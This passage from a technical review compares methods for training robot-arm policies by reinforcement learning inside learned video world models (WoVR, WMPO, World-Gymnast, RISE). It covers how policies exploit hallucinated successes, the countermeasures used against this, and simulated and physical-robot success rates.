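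Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, describe how this leads to exploitation. The video model may show the gripper closing on an object and lifting it when the real gripper would miss. Their training algorithm generates several attempts from the same starting image and reinforces the actions in those that score above the group's average. Suppose that eight attempts would all fail in reality, but the video shows one of them succeeding. That attempt scores 1 against an average of 0.125, so the policy learns to repeat it. Jiang and colleagues call such errors *hallucinations*, and they use four countermeasures:

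- The video model always sees the first real image of the episode as well as its own latest frames, which keeps the scene from drifting.
- Some rollouts start just before a critical moment, such as a grasp that the policy often misses, so that fewer errors build up before it.
- Training ignores everything after the first apparent success, because hallucinations are common from then on.
- After a first round of policy training, the improved policy collects new data, and the video model trains on these too.

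They tested two of these separately on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks. Imitation alone succeeded in 61.5 per cent of attempts and the full method in 81.5 per cent. The full method's success rate fell to 78.2 per cent without the starts near critical moments and to 71 per cent without the new data. The larger drop without new data fits the idea that the policy had moved to places where the old model was wrong, although more relevant data would also improve a model that no policy had exploited.

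Other systems limit the problem in different ways. *WMPO* (Zhu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) generates complete attempts. It fine-tunes the video model on the policy's own attempts, including failures, because public robot recordings show mostly successes. *World-Gymnast* (Sharma, Sun and colleagues, 2026) starts from images close to the video model's training data and uses GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, to judge whether the video shows success.

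| System | Length of imagined rollouts | Source of the reward | New data for the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR | until the task ends, sometimes from a late start | learned success detector | once, from the improved policy |
| WMPO | complete attempts | learned success detector | the policy's own attempts |
| World-Gymnast | up to 40 steps | GPT-4o | optional |
| RISE | at most two short series of movements | learned estimate of progress | none during policy training |

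WMPO and RISE disagree about rollout length. WMPO (Zhu et al.) argues that short rollouts make exploitation more likely because they end before anyone can see whether the task succeeded, which makes an accurate reward hard to define. RISE (Yang et al.) argues that most video models can't reliably predict a whole task.

Both choices have drawbacks. WMPO's detector checks an attempt in short clips and counts it as a success if any clip passes a threshold. If a failed attempt has 20 clips and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 18 per cent of failed attempts will count as successes. RISE depends on its estimate of progress. When Yang and colleagues left out the training that teaches this estimate to recognise failures, success at sorting bricks fell from 70 to 35 per cent. But the estimate is trained only on recordings, so its errors can't compound in imagined states,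 as they can at MOPO's edge-of-reach states.

Jiang and colleagues compared WoVR with WMPO in simulation, giving each 2,500 recorded attempts per set of tasks. Average success was 39.9 per cent with imitation alone, 46.2 with WMPO and 69.2 with WoVR. On the longest tasks, imitation alone and WMPO both had a success rate of 13.7 per cent, while WoVR reached 35.8. They attribute WMPO's lack of improvement on these tasks to unstable predictions late in its rollouts. However, WoVR also has a larger video model, so its countermeasures may not account for the whole difference.

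### Results on physical robot arms

The table gives success rates, in per cent, on physical robots.

| System | Task | Imitation alone | With training in the video model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoVR | put a banana on a plate | 46.7 | 93.3 |
| WoVR | put bread on a marker | 76.7 | 90.0 |
| RISE | sort bricks on a moving conveyor | 35 | 85 |
| RISE | pack a backpack | 30 | 85 |
| RISE | close a box | 35 | 95 |
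| World-Gymnast | open a drawer | 40 | 58 |
| World-Gymnast | close a drawer | 62 | 62 |
| World-Gymnast | put an eggplant in a sink | 4 | 72 |
| World-Gymnast | put an eggplant in a basket | 8 | 78 |

Imitation alone is a weak comparison for RISE, which also learns from failed attempts and human corrections. RECAP, which learns from the same kinds of recordings without a video model, scored 50, 40 and 60 per cent on the three tasks, at least 35 points below RISE on each. Recorded data remained important to RISE. In a test on brick sorting, Yang and colleagues got the best results when recordings made up 60 per cent of the training data. With only 10 per cent recordings, the success rate was 5 per cent.

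Sharma and colleagues also tried using their video model more cautiously. They generated attempts with it, kept those the judge counted as successes, and trained the policy to imitate them. This gave 30, 60, 10 and 17 per cent on the four tasks in the table, little better than ordinary imitation and far below reinforcement learning in the same video model. Filtering out apparent failures was therefore not enough to produce the gains seen with reinforcement learning.

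These results show that policies can improve in imperfect video models, but the predicted success rate gives no guarantee for a new policy. Trials on the robot can provide a lower bound on its success rate. Jiang and colleagues ran 30 trials of each task, and the policy completed the banana task in 28. If the trials were independent and typical of later use, the true success rate is at least about 80 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This bound requires no assumption about the video model, but it does require running the policy on the robot.
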